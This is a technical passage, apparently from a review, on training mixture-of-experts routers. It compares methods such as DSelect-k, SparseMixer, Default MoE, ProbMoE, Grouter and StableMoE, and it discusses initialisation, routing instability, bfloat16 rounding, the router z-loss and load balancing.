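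Such overrides may be harmless. Suppose that one expert's score is 0.3 too high for every token. A bias of −0.3 cancels the excess, and the expert loses first place for most tokens. The adjusted scores still depend on each token's content, so the routes can still be sensible. Overrides would be harmful if the bias also outweighed the differences between tokens. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to compare the loss on the chosen routes with the loss on others.

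### The scale of the first weights

The size of the router's initial weights affects later training but not the first routes. If a token's two selected scores are 2.0 and 1.0, their gate weights are 0.73 and 0.27. With initial router weights a tenth as large, the scores are 0.2 and 0.1, and the gate weights are nearly equal at 0.52 and 0.48. Smaller weights also make the initial random ranking easier to change. AdamW's steps are about the same size whatever the size of the weights, so a given number of steps changes smaller weights proportionally more. The drawback is that many more tokens change experts early in training.

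Large initial weights can saturate the gates. In the infinite-width analysis by Dhir and colleagues, the gates saturate after one step even from an ordinary initialisation, so the learning rate matters as well as the initial scale. Vankadara, Haas and colleagues write in *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts* that developers still lack a principled way to adjust these settings as the width, depth, sparsity and number of experts grow. They derive rules for several of these cases.

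In Hernanz's experiments, halving Muon's learning rate removed about three quarters of the extra correction needed from the bias in the first layer and slightly improved the final loss. In tuning runs half as long, the higher rate had given a loss 0.003 lower. Some problems that seem to come from a bad start may therefore come from a learning rate that suits a shorter run. Hernanz gave every weight matrix the same initial scale, so the experiment doesn't show how much smaller initial router weights would have helped.

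### Starting from a dense model

Developers can also avoid randomly initialised experts. In sparse upcycling, they copy the feed-forward block of a trained dense model to make every expert, and add a router with random weights. Every expert starts out trained. If the gate weights sum to 1, the new layer initially computes exactly what the old one did, so changing a token's route causes no jump in the output.

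Identical experts, however, give the router no gradient from the prediction loss, as in Rastegar's example. They begin to differ only because the random router sends them different tokens, so their first differences reflect an arbitrary sorting of tokens. Wang and colleagues suggest in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that upcycling probably explains why the experts in Mistral's 2024 model specialise so little, although they didn't test this.

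*Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Routing in Visual Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes a video-generation model built from a dense model with about 5 billion parameters. The routed experts started as exact copies of the dense model's feed-forward blocks, the shared experts started close to zero, and only the routers were initialised randomly. Training led to five kinds of failure, from general routing collapse to a deadlock confined to certain layers. Raising the strength of the balancing loss from 0.01 to 0.08 changed the distribution of tokens over experts in the deadlocked layers by less than 0.05 percent.

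Rounding in bfloat16, the standard number format for training large models, caused some of the trouble. The format stores only two to three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so an update of 0.00001 leaves a weight of that size unchanged. Copied weights have already grown to full size, and developers often train them further with small steps, so many updates can disappear in this way. An expert that appears stuck because of a poor start may instead be losing its updates to rounding. *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Routing in Visual Diffusion Transformers* avoids this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights for the updates and converting it to bfloat16 only for the computation, which is standard practice elsewhere.

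## Experiments with routers that receive a fuller gradient

A direct test of whether the missing gradient harms training is to supply it and change nothing else. Most methods that supply it also change which experts run, how many run, or what the layer outputs, so a gain could come from any of these changes.

### DSelect-k: a gradient for every expert early in training

Hazimeh, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *DSelect-k*, designed a router that starts by running all the experts and ends by running at most $k$. It gives each expert a binary number, so two bits are enough to pick one expert out of four. The router has $k$ selectors, each of which learns its own bits. A bit cannot change gradually, so each selector stores an ordinary number $t$ and passes it through the smooth-step function, which the COMET router later applied to decision trees:

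$$S(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t \le -\gamma/2 \\ -\dfrac{2t^3}{\gamma^3} + \dfrac{3t}{2\gamma} + \dfrac12 & -\gamma/2 < t < \gamma/2 \\ 1 & t \ge \gamma/2 \end{cases}$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets the width of the region in which the bit is fractional. If a selector's two bits are 0.9 and 0.2, it gives the four experts weights of 0.08, 0.72, 0.02 and 0.18, so all four run and receive a gradient. Once both bits are exactly 0 or 1, a single expert has all the weight. A penalty on mixed weights makes this happen sooner. The function is flat at both ends, so if the choice doesn't depend on the input, a bit that reaches 0 or 1 never moves again. DSelect-k therefore provides the missing gradient only early in training. On five benchmark settings, the bits took between 0.04 and 80 percent of training to reach 0 or 1, and training used 0.6 to 1.5 times as much computation as top-k.

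In one synthetic test, Hazimeh and colleagues froze 16 experts, four of which were exact copies of the experts that had generated the data, and trained only the router. The top-k router's weights kept jumping between experts, and it ended with only one of the four correct experts, while DSelect-k found all four. This is about the hardest case for top-k routing because the router made one choice for all inputs, so an expert it left out got no gradient from any of them. In a language model, other tokens can still raise that expert's score.

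The best-known result comes from a recommender system with billions of training examples, where DSelect-k improved predictions by 22 percent, which matches the average relative improvement over eight tasks, such as predicting clicks and likes. For each task, the router selected one fixed pair of the eight experts. The top-k baseline did remarkably badly. On one task its AUC, the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one, was 0.508, where guessing would give 0.5. On another it was 0.667, against 0.926 for DSelect-k.

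The gains were much smaller on MovieLens, where Hazimeh and colleagues trained each tuned model from 100 random starts. When the router chose experts separately for each example, DSelect-k lowered the loss by 0.5 to 1.7 percent. A dense softmax mixture, which runs all eight experts and so has a complete gradient, did worse than top-k in all three MovieLens settings. Hazimeh and colleagues suspect overfitting. On overlapping handwritten digits, the dense mixture did slightly better than both sparse routers.

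### SparseMixer: a better estimate from one expert

SparseMixer has to halve the layer's output during training to measure the slope halfway between the sampled expert's output and zero, but the finished model won't halve its output. Liu and colleagues therefore use the halfway slope only when the sampled expert isn't the router's first choice. Training went worse when they used it every time.

SparseMixer also restricts its sampling, because the models trained much worse without the restriction. It considers an expert only if the gap between that expert's score and the top score is at most a tenth of the two scores' combined size. If the top score is 2.0, another expert needs at least 1.64. In the four-expert example, the other scores were 1.0, 0.5 and 0.4, so SparseMixer would always choose expert 1. The method therefore improves the router's choice between experts with nearly equal scores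 but doesn't explore far beyond them.

Liu and colleagues added SparseMixer to Switch Transformers with 2 to 16 experts and trained them to translate English into German. With SparseMixer, the models needed 40 to 50 percent fewer updates to reach the same training performance, and each update took no longer. BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, rose from 28.17 to 28.72 with two experts, from 27.99 to 28.12 with eight, and from 27.81 to 28.08 with sixteen. The gain was largest with two experts, even though more outputs are missing from the gradient when there are more experts. Overfitting complicates that comparison, since the larger models had lower training loss but worse translations.

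The baseline was also weak. A dense Transformer scored 28.33, better than every Switch model without SparseMixer, and Liu and colleagues had not tuned the settings specific to mixtures of experts. SparseMixer also adds a learned scale to the layer's output, which by itself helped training.

In a later comparison on language models, however, Panda, Baherwani and colleagues (*Dense Backpropagation Improves Training for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, 2025) found that SparseMixer had worse perplexity than ordinary top-k routing after 24 billion tokens. They attribute this to noise from sampling, and cite a 2024 report by the SparseMixer team that the method trails top-k for the first 500 billion tokens.

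### ReMoE: ReLU in place of top-k

ReMoE (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2025) replaces the ranking of experts with a ReLU. It applies the ReLU to each router score and uses the result as the gate weight, so every expert with a positive score runs. A penalty on the gate weights, whose strength adjusts automatically during training, brings the average number of active experts down to $k$.

ReMoE removes the jumps, because an expert's gate weight grows from zero when it switches on. But a token still gives no gradient to the experts that are switched off for it. ReMoE is therefore mainly a test of whether the jumps do harm, although the paper calls it fully differentiable. Near the start of training, almost all experts run, so they do get a gradient, but those steps are slow.

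In the original experiments, the loss jumped at about 2 billion tokens, recovered, and then fell below the loss with top-k routing. Panda and colleagues reproduced the slow start and the jump, but in their models the loss never recovered, despite more than 1,000 GPU hours of attempts. They used different training data, so it is unclear whether the method or its settings caused the failure.

### Default MoE: average outputs for the experts that did not run

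Panda and colleagues' own method keeps top-k selection and fills in the missing outputs with averages. For each expert, it maintains a running average $\hat E_i$ of the outputs that the expert has recently produced for other tokens. The layer then computes

$$y = \sum_{i \in T(x)} \pi_i\,E_i(x) \;+ \sum_{i \notin T(x)} \pi_i\,\hat E_i$$

where $\pi_i$ is the expert's share of a softmax over all the scores. Differentiating this gives an unselected expert's score the gradient $\pi_j\,\nabla_y L \cdot (\hat E_j - y)$, which now includes an estimate of what that expert would have contributed.

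In the four-expert example, expert 4 had the right answer, 5, but the softmax gradient lowered its score. Suppose experts 3 and 4 have average outputs of 2 and 3. Expert 4's score then gets a gradient of about −0.8, and gradient descent raises it. If expert 4's average were −1 instead, the gradient would be about +0.8 and its score would fall, even though its output for this token would still be correct. An average contains no information about what an expert would do with one token, which is what the router needs to tell tokens apart. The averages also come only from tokens that the router sent to the expert, which may not resemble the rest.

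The method stores only one extra vector per expert. It lowered training speed by 1.9 percent in a model with 2 billion parameters and by less than 0.2 percent in one with 7 billion.

Panda and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter models on 160 billion tokens, using the learning rate that worked best for top-k. With 8 experts and $k = 1$, Default MoE averaged 47.9 on 13 benchmarks, compared with 46.9 for top-k, and scored higher on 11 of them. With 32 experts and $k = 4$, it averaged 49.5, compared with 49.4 for top-k, and scored lower on six. Each average has a standard error of 0.4, so the smaller gain is indistinguishable from zero. Default MoE needed 9 percent fewer tokens than top-k to reach the same perplexity.

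The clearest benefit may be stability. At a learning rate about 30 percent higher, a single badly unbalanced step could cause a large loss spike in the top-k model, but Panda and colleagues never saw this with Default MoE.

They also compared each router's gradient with the one it would get if all eight experts ran. At $k = 1$, Default MoE came much closer to the full gradient than top-k did, mainly in the first few layers. In those layers the router spreads its probability widely, so the experts that don't run have substantial weight. In later layers it usually puts most of its probability on one expert, so the missing terms are small. The missing gradient therefore seems to matter mostly in early layers, at least when the experts are weighted by the trained router's probabilities.

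Default MoE includes the averages in the sum, so it changes the layer's output as well as the gradient. Some of the gain could come from the change in output.

Panda and colleagues also suggest why earlier methods did less well in their experiments. All their models balance the load over the whole batch, which improves ordinary top-k routing considerably. They think earlier methods had partly been compensating for poor load balancing. If so, published gains over a baseline with only local balancing overstate the value of a better gradient.

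### ProbMoE: trying other sets of experts

ProbMoE, by Zhao and colleagues, samples the experts during training instead of estimating the outputs of those that don't run. It converts each expert's score $h_i$ into odds of $e^{h_i}$, then samples a set of $k$ experts with probability proportional to the product of its members' odds. Only the sampled experts run, but every score gets a gradient because exactly $k$ experts must run, so raising one expert's probability lowers the others'. After training, the model uses the top $k$ experts instead of sampling.

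Zhao and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a particular task. They used OLMoE, with 7 billion parameters, and Qwen1.5-MoE, with 14.3 billion. One control freezes the router and trains only the rest of the model. The other, DenseMixer, runs every expert on every token during training and uses a straight-through gradient, so its router has all the outputs that top-k leaves out. DenseMixer needs far more memory. An optimised version of ProbMoE takes about as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

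In the table, "mathematics" is the percentage of GSM8K problems solved, and the mean also covers law, translation, programming and summarising.

| Router during fine-tuning | OLMoE, mathematics | OLMoE, mean of five tasks | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, mean of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 44.9 | 29.9 | 53.4 | 38.5 |
| Ordinary top-k | 45.9 | 31.1 | 53.3 | 36.9 |
| DenseMixer | 47.0 | 33.4 | 55.0 | 38.9 |
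| ProbMoE | 50.2 | 34.6 | 53.3 | 41.3 |
| Default MoE | – | – | 51.0 | 35.6 |
| ReMoE | – | – | 46.3 | 29.5 |
| SparseMixer | – | – | 1.3 | 2.1 |

Compared with freezing the router, training it with its usual incomplete gradient raised the score by 1.2 points on OLMoE but lowered it by 1.6 points on Qwen. DenseMixer scored higher than ordinary top-k on both models, but on Qwen it was only 0.4 points better than the frozen router.

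ProbMoE has the highest mean scores, but the evidence for it is uneven. The law, translation and summary tests have only 100 items each, and another language model graded the answers. Some ProbMoE runs trained for longer than the standard schedule, and the baseline scores come from the DenseMixer project's published results rather than new runs. The mathematics result on OLMoE is better supported, because the test has 1,319 problems and the gain of 4.3 points is about twice the standard error of the difference. On Qwen there was no gain in mathematics.

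The gradient apparently has to match the way the router picks experts. When Zhao and colleagues combined sampling with DenseMixer's gradient, the average mathematics score over three seeds was 46.6, against 50.2 for the full ProbMoE method, so sampling alone doesn't explain the OLMoE result. Top-k selection with ProbMoE's gradient also did worse than the full method.

The very low scores of SparseMixer and ReMoE are weak evidence about their gradients, because both methods change what the layer computes and were applied here to a model that had already learned to work with top-k routing. Since all the fine-tuning experiments started from such a model, they don't settle whether a fuller gradient would help a router that starts from random weights.

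### Designs without hard selection

Some designs avoid the selection problem by blending instead of choosing. In Soft MoE, which Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues introduced for images in 2023, each expert processes a few weighted averages of all the image's tokens, and each token then receives a weighted mix of the results. Every step is smooth, so every expert gets a gradient. This is awkward for text generation, because a language model learns to predict each token from those before it, and an average over the whole text would include the tokens it has to predict. When the model generates text, the later tokens don't exist yet. In *Lory* (2024), Zhong, Xia and colleagues instead blended the experts' parameters into one merged expert for each segment of text, with weights computed from the previous segment. They trained models of up to 30 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens and clearly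 beat dense models with as many active parameters. Routing is coarser, however, because all tokens in a segment share one blend.

### Routes that the model does not learn

If the quality of the router's gradient matters a great deal, a router with no gradient should do badly. Hash routing is the simplest test of this. In *Hash Layers for Large Sparse Models* (2021), Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues assigned every word in the vocabulary to an expert before training and never changed the assignment. They reported results as good as or better than those of the Switch Transformer's learned router. The assignment doesn't depend on context, so "bank" goes to the same expert in a text about rivers as in one about loans. A rule this crude could match a learned router only if the experts adapt well to whatever tokens they are given, or if the learned router wasn't very good.

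Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Grouter*, fixed the routes in advance too, but took them from a well-trained model. They trained a small network to reproduce the scores of the first router in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The network has 60 million parameters, most of them in its table of token vectors. After a brief adjustment to even out the load, they froze it and used its routes in every layer of a new model. The new model then had to train only its experts and other weights. (An earlier method, StableMoE, freezes a copy of the model's own router partway through training.)

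A model with 550 million parameters reportedly reached the baseline's final loss with 23.3 percent of the data. The baseline used top-k routing with a balancing loss and a router z-loss.

| New model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss, top-k | Loss, Grouter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small version of GPT-OSS | 0.35 billion | 30 billion | 3.346 | 2.940 |
| Small version of DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 1 billion | 30 billion | 3.057 | 2.469 |
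| Small version of Qwen3 | 3 billion | 50 billion | 2.740 | 1.763 |
| Same, with twice as many experts | 7 billion | 50 billion | 2.633 | 1.648 |

A drop in loss from 2.740 to 1.763 means that the model assigns about 2.7 times as much probability, on average, to the correct next token. Changes to a router rarely have even a tenth of that effect. Yet the model's average score on six benchmarks rose by only 2.8 points.

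One possible explanation is that the routes leak information about later tokens. Grouter's network is a Transformer encoder, which normally processes the whole text at once, including the tokens that the new model has to predict. Its choice of 8 experts out of 128 can carry about 40 bits of information, while identifying one token in a vocabulary of 150,000 takes about 17 bits. Even a little information about later tokens could lower the loss without making the model more capable. The gap between the models also kept widening during training, which might happen if the new model were gradually learning to use this information.

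Two results count against this explanation. In a comparison of designs after 10 billion tokens, a decoder, which normally processes only earlier tokens, gave a loss of 3.34, nearly as good as the encoder's 3.32. However, that comparison ended well before the main run reached 2.469. Xu and colleagues also derived a Grouter from a 550-million-parameter model they had trained themselves. A new model using those routes only roughly matched the baseline, although leakage should have helped it too. This suggests that much of the gain depends on the source model. Qwen3 had trained on 36 trillion tokens, and its routes may pass on some of what it learned about language.

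The weaker source provides the fairer test of fixed routing. Its results come from a small model trained on 30 billion tokens, where frozen routes shared by every layer did about as well as routers that learned throughout training.

*Eigenvectors of Experts are Training-free Non-collapsing Routers* (Do, Le and Tran, 2026) also routes without training a router, but in models that have already been trained. The method multiplies each of an expert's weight matrices by its own transpose and takes the eigenvectors of the result, which are the directions in which the matrix acts. It averages the eigenvectors most similar to the expert's existing row in the router and uses that average as a new row. The final gate weights blend the old router with the new one. With all experts kept, this raised GPT-OSS-20B's average score on eight benchmarks from 48.8 to 55.2.

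That doesn't show that a model could train with such a router. The experts had developed under a learned router, which also helps to select the eigenvectors, and Do and colleagues tuned the blend on data from the tasks. The starting point was also low, since the original model scored 29.0 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense on which guessing gives 25. In a separate test of text representations, the scores of a purely eigenvector-based router beat the OLMoE model on only 37 percent of tasks.

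### How much a better gradient is worth

If fixed routes do nearly as well as learned ones, the routes may not matter much. Experts can adapt to the tokens they receive, and earlier layers can adapt the token vectors to the router, as in the models with a fixed random router. Even a perfect router gradient would then improve the model little. But fixed routes would also do nearly as well if top-k training found routes hardly better than arbitrary ones while much better routes existed, and in that case a better gradient could help a lot.

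To tell these apart, we need to know how well a model can perform with good routes. DenseMixer gives the closest estimate for fine-tuning, because its router is trained using every expert's output. It gained 3.5 points over frozen routes on OLMoE and 0.4 on Qwen, which suggests some room for improvement, but not a lot. However, its straight-through gradient is biased, and small changes to an already trained router may miss much better routes. Grouter's results suggest far more room for improvement, if its gains come from better routes.

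| Method | Extra computation in training | Largest controlled test | Gain over top-k | Main confounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSelect-k | 0.6 to 1.5 times top-k's total | recommender with billions of examples | 22% there, 0.5 to 1.7% on MovieLens | one choice per task, very weak baseline |
| SparseMixer | none measurable | translation, 16 experts | 0.1 to 0.6 BLEU | untuned baseline, added output scale |
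| Default MoE | up to 2% | 2 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens | 0.1 to 1.0 benchmark points | changed layer output |
| ProbMoE | slight | fine-tuning, 14.3 billion parameters | 3.5 to 4.3 points | longer training, tiny test sets |
| Grouter | 19% of the baseline's total to reach equal loss, excluding the source model | 7 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | loss lower by 0.4 to 1.0 | knowledge from a larger model, possible leakage |

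The experiments use different measures, so their gains can't be compared directly. Still, the very large gains come from experiments that used the weakest baseline or had help from a much larger model. Default MoE had the strongest baseline and the longest language-model training, and its gain was small. That gain is the best available estimate of what a fuller gradient adds to pretraining, though an exact gradient might add more, since Default MoE's averages supply only part of the missing information.

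At least one large released model was trained with a fuller router gradient. According to the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), Microsoft used SparseMixer to train the router of Phi-3.5-MoE, which has 42 billion parameters, 6.6 billion of them active for each token. The SparseMixer team's *GRIN* (2024) describes a model of the same shape that outperformed a 7-billion-parameter dense model and matched a 14-billion-parameter one. These results show that SparseMixer works at this scale, but a comparison with dense models can't show that it works better than ordinary top-k training. Finding that out is expensive if the method really trails top-k for the first 500 billion tokens, because any shorter trial would favour top-k.

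## Experiments on unstable routing during training

Researchers use "instability" for three different problems. The router may keep changing which experts it sends the same input to as training goes on, which is called routing fluctuation. Its scores may grow so large that rounding errors distort the gate weights and the loss spikes. Or the load may gradually concentrate on a few experts. Any of these can occur alone. Even when the load is perfectly balanced, a layer can send its tokens to different experts at every step, or rounding errors can ruin the run.

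### How often tokens change experts

*StableMoE* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2022) measured routing fluctuation in BASE Layer, an older design that gives each token one expert and uses an auction to even out the load. Every 500 steps of a 60,000-step run, the researchers recorded the expert chosen for each token in a validation set. The last recorded change of expert came after the first fifth of training for 40.9 percent of tokens, after the halfway point for 29.1 percent, and in the last fifth for 15.4 percent.

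Dai and colleagues argue that this wastes data, because one input trains several experts in turn but the finished model uses only one of them. Their remedy, StableMoE, has two stages. For the first 6,000 steps, the model learns top-1 routes with a balancing loss, while a small second router learns to predict those routes from each token's identity, without its context. StableMoE then freezes the second router and uses its routes for the remaining 54,000 steps, while the gate weights continue to train.

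| Model | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| BASE Layer | 20.04 |
| BASE Layer with routes frozen after 6,000 steps | 19.41 |
| Switch Transformer | 19.79 |
| Hash routing | 19.63 |
| StableMoE, first stage throughout | 19.48 |
| StableMoE, both stages | 19.28 |

Freezing the routes lowered perplexity by 0.63 in BASE Layer but by only 0.20 in StableMoE. StableMoE therefore had most of its lead over BASE Layer even without freezing. The 0.20 doesn't isolate the harm from fluctuating routes, because StableMoE's second stage also drops the balancing loss and makes the routes independent of context. Hash routing, whose arbitrary routes never change, beat both BASE Layer and the Switch Transformer. Its perplexity gap to StableMoE was 0.35, which shrank to 0.15 in larger models with 64 experts.

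### When a change of route is useful

A router that starts with random weights has to change its routes to improve them, so some fluctuation is learning. Counting the changes can't separate learning from noise, because even if a token switched between experts at random, its route would match its final one more often as the end of training approached. A change is an improvement if the new expert gives a lower loss than the old one would have given at the same moment, and the change hardly matters if the two experts produce similar outputs. Dai and colleagues did not run this comparison, but they varied when they froze the routes. Perplexity was 19.28 when they froze them after 6,000 steps, 19.34 after 15,000 and 19.41 after 30,000.

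If the later changes had improved the routes much, freezing the router later should have helped. However, the frozen router used only each token's identity, so it would have lost any improvement that depended on context. Dai and colleagues also tried four frozen routers that used context. These did slightly worse, possibly because the recorded routes were too weak a signal to train them.

Kada, Yoshihashi and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher-Guided Routing for Sparse Vision Mixture-of-Experts*, found similar fluctuation in image classifiers, where each token is a patch of an image. Early in training, the ordinary router's choices in consecutive epochs often agreed only 50 to 60 percent of the time. Halfway through training, its choice still differed from its final one for about 40 percent of inputs.

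Kada and colleagues attribute this instability to the missing gradient, so they give the router a target for every expert. They freeze a trained dense teacher model and attach small routers to its intermediate layers. They train these teacher routers with one loss that spreads the load across experts and another that encourages confident choices. The sparse model's own routers then learn to match the teacher routers' probabilities. Routing agreement between epochs stayed at about 80 percent. With one expert per token, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, rose from 77.9 to 78.8 percent in the smallest model and from 84.0 to 85.5 percent in the largest.

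The teacher routers provide a consistent way of grouping similar patches, and the experts can then adapt to the groups. The routers never learn which of the sparse model's experts would process a patch best, because neither of their losses depends on the experts' outputs. Top-k routing lacks this same information, so the gain suggests that consistent, sensible groups help even without it.

A small model with eight experts reached 77.4 percent accuracy without guidance, 77.8 percent with guidance throughout training, and 78.1 percent with guidance for only the first half. The differences are small, but they suggest that the prediction loss can improve the routes once the early confusion is over. In another test, the teacher's features determined the routes even in the finished model, and accuracy reached 80.2 percent. Much better routes may therefore exist, but some of this gain could come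 from information about the answer in the teacher's choice of experts, since the teacher alone classifies 83.1 percent of images correctly.

Kada and colleagues also say that balancing losses can increase fluctuation. This is plausible because a balancing loss pushes tokens away from crowded experts, and which experts are crowded changes from batch to batch. Their method applies the balancing loss to the teacher's routers instead of the sparse model's. The higher agreement is consistent with their claim, but they did not test the balancing loss separately.

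*Improving Routing in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Graph of Tokens* (2025) proposes another remedy, which is to let similar tokens influence one another's routes. A small change in one token's vector should then be less likely to move that token to a different expert.

### Why large scores lead to rounding errors

The gap between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers grows with their size. It is about 0.016 between 2 and 4, 0.25 between 32 and 64, and 8 between 1,024 and 2,048. A softmax depends on the differences between scores, and rounding can erase those differences when the scores are large.

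The exponential then amplifies the error. If rounding changes one score by $\delta$, that expert's weight relative to the others changes by a factor of $e^\delta$. An error of 0.008 changes it by less than 1 percent, and an error of 0.5 by as much as 65 percent. *ST-MoE* (Zoph, Bello and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which ten experts have a score of 128 and an eleventh has 128.5. The eleventh should get 14.2 percent of the weight, but bfloat16 rounds 128.5 to 128, so all eleven get 9.1 percent. Because the scores are now tied, the router's choice among these experts is also arbitrary.

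The prediction loss does little to keep the router's scores small. Adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax unchanged, so the scores can all drift upwards together without affecting the loss until rounding errors become large enough to change the softmax.

For Switch Transformer, Fedus and colleagues trained a 32-expert model in three ways and compared the losses early in training. The run that used bfloat16 throughout diverged, with a loss of 3.780. The run that used float32 throughout, which rounds 65,536 times more finely, reached 1.718. Using float32 only inside the router gave a loss of 1.716. This run was as fast as the bfloat16 one, processing 1,390 examples per second, compared with 1,160 for float32 throughout. All three runs lacked a gradient through the choice of expert and differed only in number format, so rounding in the router was enough to make one diverge.

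Fedus and colleagues also reduced the variance of the initial weights tenfold. After 3,500 steps, three runs with the smaller weights had a mean loss of 2.72 and a standard deviation of 0.01. With the usual weights, the mean was 3.60 and the standard deviation 0.68. Ordinary initialisation therefore made early training very sensitive to the random seed. But the change applied to the whole model, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the router's weights. It also doesn't show whether the difference lasted beyond those early steps.

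### The router z-loss

Zoph and colleagues found that using float32 inside the router was no longer enough to stabilize their largest models. To compare remedies, they wanted a model that became unstable fairly often but needed little enough compute to train repeatedly. They chose one with 32 experts and trained it on multilingual text for 20,000 steps per run.

| Change to the model | Stable runs | Mean loss |
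|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 6 | 1.755 |
| Router z-loss | 3 of 3 | 1.741 |
| Slight random noise in the router | 3 of 3 | 1.777 |
| Dropout (randomly switching off units) | 3 of 3 | 1.822 |
| Simpler feed-forward blocks | 3 of 3 | 1.849 |
| No learned scale in the normalisation layers | 3 of 3 | 2.020 |
| Tight limit on the size of updates | 3 of 3 | 4.206 |

Three stable runs are weak evidence that any single remedy works. If a third of runs fail, three in a row will succeed by luck 30 percent of the time. But all 18 modified runs were stable, which would happen by luck less than 0.1 percent of the time, so at least some of the changes must have helped. The z-loss was the only change that didn't worsen the loss, and its apparent improvement of 0.014 is smaller than the variation between seeds.

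The z-loss is a penalty on the scores $h_j$, averaged over the $B$ tokens in a batch:

$$L_z = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} Z_b^2, \qquad Z_b = \log\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{h_j(x_b)}$$

When one score is much larger than the others, $Z_b$ is close to that score, so the penalty grows roughly as its square. Zoph and colleagues multiplied the z-loss by 0.001 before adding it to the total loss. They explain that capping the scores would not work as well, because the cap would apply after the rounding. It would also make all scores above the cap equal, which is another rounding error.

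Two of the other remedies removed multiplications that are also common in dense models, and Zoph and colleagues found that a similar penalty on attention scores helped too. Some of the instability in these runs was therefore unrelated to choosing experts. Their models had an encoder, which processes the input, and a separate decoder, which generates the output. They found that decoder-only models, the usual design for language models today, were more stable, and suspected that this was because they have fewer exponentials.

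*OLMoE* tested the z-loss in a decoder-only model, also with a weight of 0.001. The z-loss reduced the number of loss spikes and lowered the loss, but slowed training by about 2 percent. It changed ImageNet accuracy by between −0.2 and +0.1 points in the image classifiers of Kada and colleagues, which had no reported problem with exploding scores.

### How a z-loss can do harm

Many engineers also use the z-loss for load balancing, but Li, Jin and colleagues found that its effect varied by layer in their 50-billion-parameter models. A large z-loss weight helped the early layers but caused severe expert collapse in the last one.

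A small z-loss doesn't imply a balanced load. In a layer with four experts whose scores are all 0, $Z$ is 1.39 and the penalty is 1.92. If one score is 0 and the other three are −20, the penalty is almost zero, even though one expert has almost all the weight. Four equal scores of −1.39 also bring the penalty to almost zero, so the z-loss can be equally low for an even router and a completely lopsided one.

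For one token, the gradient of the z-loss with respect to score $h_j$ is $2Zp_j$, where $p_j$ is expert $j$'s softmax probability over all experts. When $Z$ is positive, the z-loss lowers the most probable expert's score fastest, which evens out the probabilities. When $Z$ is negative, it raises that expert's score fastest and widens its lead. This wider lead might contribute to collapse when the z-loss is strong, but the formula doesn't explain why the last layer suffers most.

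Li and colleagues call a layer over-specialised if a few experts receive most of the tokens or most of the gate weight, and under-specialised if its experts are nearly interchangeable. Interchangeable experts can still have different parameters, because random initialisation and noisy early updates leave differences that have little to do with the experts' roles.

A token count doesn't depend on what an expert does with its tokens, so it can't reveal under-specialisation, just as it didn't reveal the almost unused lower layers that Jin and colleagues found. Counts can also hide domination by a few experts when $k$ is more than 1. Suppose four experts process 100 tokens with $k = 2$, and every token goes to either expert 1 or 2 with a gate weight of 0.9 and to either expert 3 or 4 with a gate weight of 0.1. If each expert gets 50 tokens, the maximum violation is zero. But experts 1 and 2 each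 have a total gate weight of 45, against an average of 25, so the maximum violation calculated from gate weights is 0.8.

The weight-based measure that Li and colleagues recommend would also miss some redundant layers, because when all the selected experts have nearly tied scores, their total gate weights can be even too. Their other measure, the gap between the highest and lowest selected scores, is more informative in that case. But the gap can only be interpreted relative to the overall size of the scores, since dividing all the router's weights by ten also divides every gap by ten without changing any routes.

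### Balancing over small or large batches

Local balancing, which evens out the load within the few sequences on one processor, can hold back specialisation. *Demons in the Detail* compares it with balancing over many more sequences at three model sizes:

| Model and training data | Sequences balanced together | Perplexity | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens | 4 | 7.347 | 21.3 |
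| | 512 | 7.198 | 25.4 |
| 15 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens | 16 | 5.778 | 48.1 |
| | 512 | 5.603 | 54.3 |
| 43 billion parameters, 120 billion tokens | 8 | 5.862 | 42.1 |
| | 128 | 5.779 | 46.3 |

A larger group contains more tokens, which makes the load estimate less noisy, and its text is more varied. To separate these effects, one experiment estimated the load from a random sample of the whole batch's tokens that was no larger than a local group. In the smallest model, perplexity was 7.383 with local groups of two sequences, 7.214 with the random sample, and 7.198 with the global batch. Nearly all the benefit of global balancing therefore came from the more varied text. Weakening the local loss helped much less. In a shorter run, the best setting improved perplexity by only 0.013, compared with 0.129 for global balancing.

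Global balancing slowed training of the largest model by 5.8 percent, mostly because the load became less even across processors. Adding a very weak local loss cut the slowdown to 2.6 percent and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795.

In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion with data for which they could define good routes in advance. They mixed Wikipedia articles in eight languages that use different scripts and trained a one-layer model with 32 experts and $k = 4$. Their reference router reserves four experts for each language. It sends tokens that clearly belong to one language to that language's experts, and lets the model learn the routes for the rest, such as digits and punctuation.

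Across 98 configurations, the amount of text over which the load was balanced mattered more than the balancing method. When the load had to be even within each sequence, weaker balancing let experts specialise by language but left some of them underused. Balancing over more sequences improved both specialisation and expert use, and all four methods did well with enough text. Falke and colleagues confirmed the finding in a model 35 times larger. However, the advantage of specialisation depends on letting experts accept enough tokens from one processor. With a tight cap, a sequence in one language overfills its experts, and the layer drops the excess tokens.

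The reference router also had a lower loss than every learned router tested. This is evidence that ordinary training missed better routes, at least in this small model. We can't tell from this whether the missing gradient was responsible, because the reference router also keeps about half the tokens on the same experts from the first step, so their routing doesn't fluctuate. Forcing all tokens to follow the language rule gave the highest loss, so learned routing was still useful for tokens that several languages share.

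### What balancing does to the router's weights

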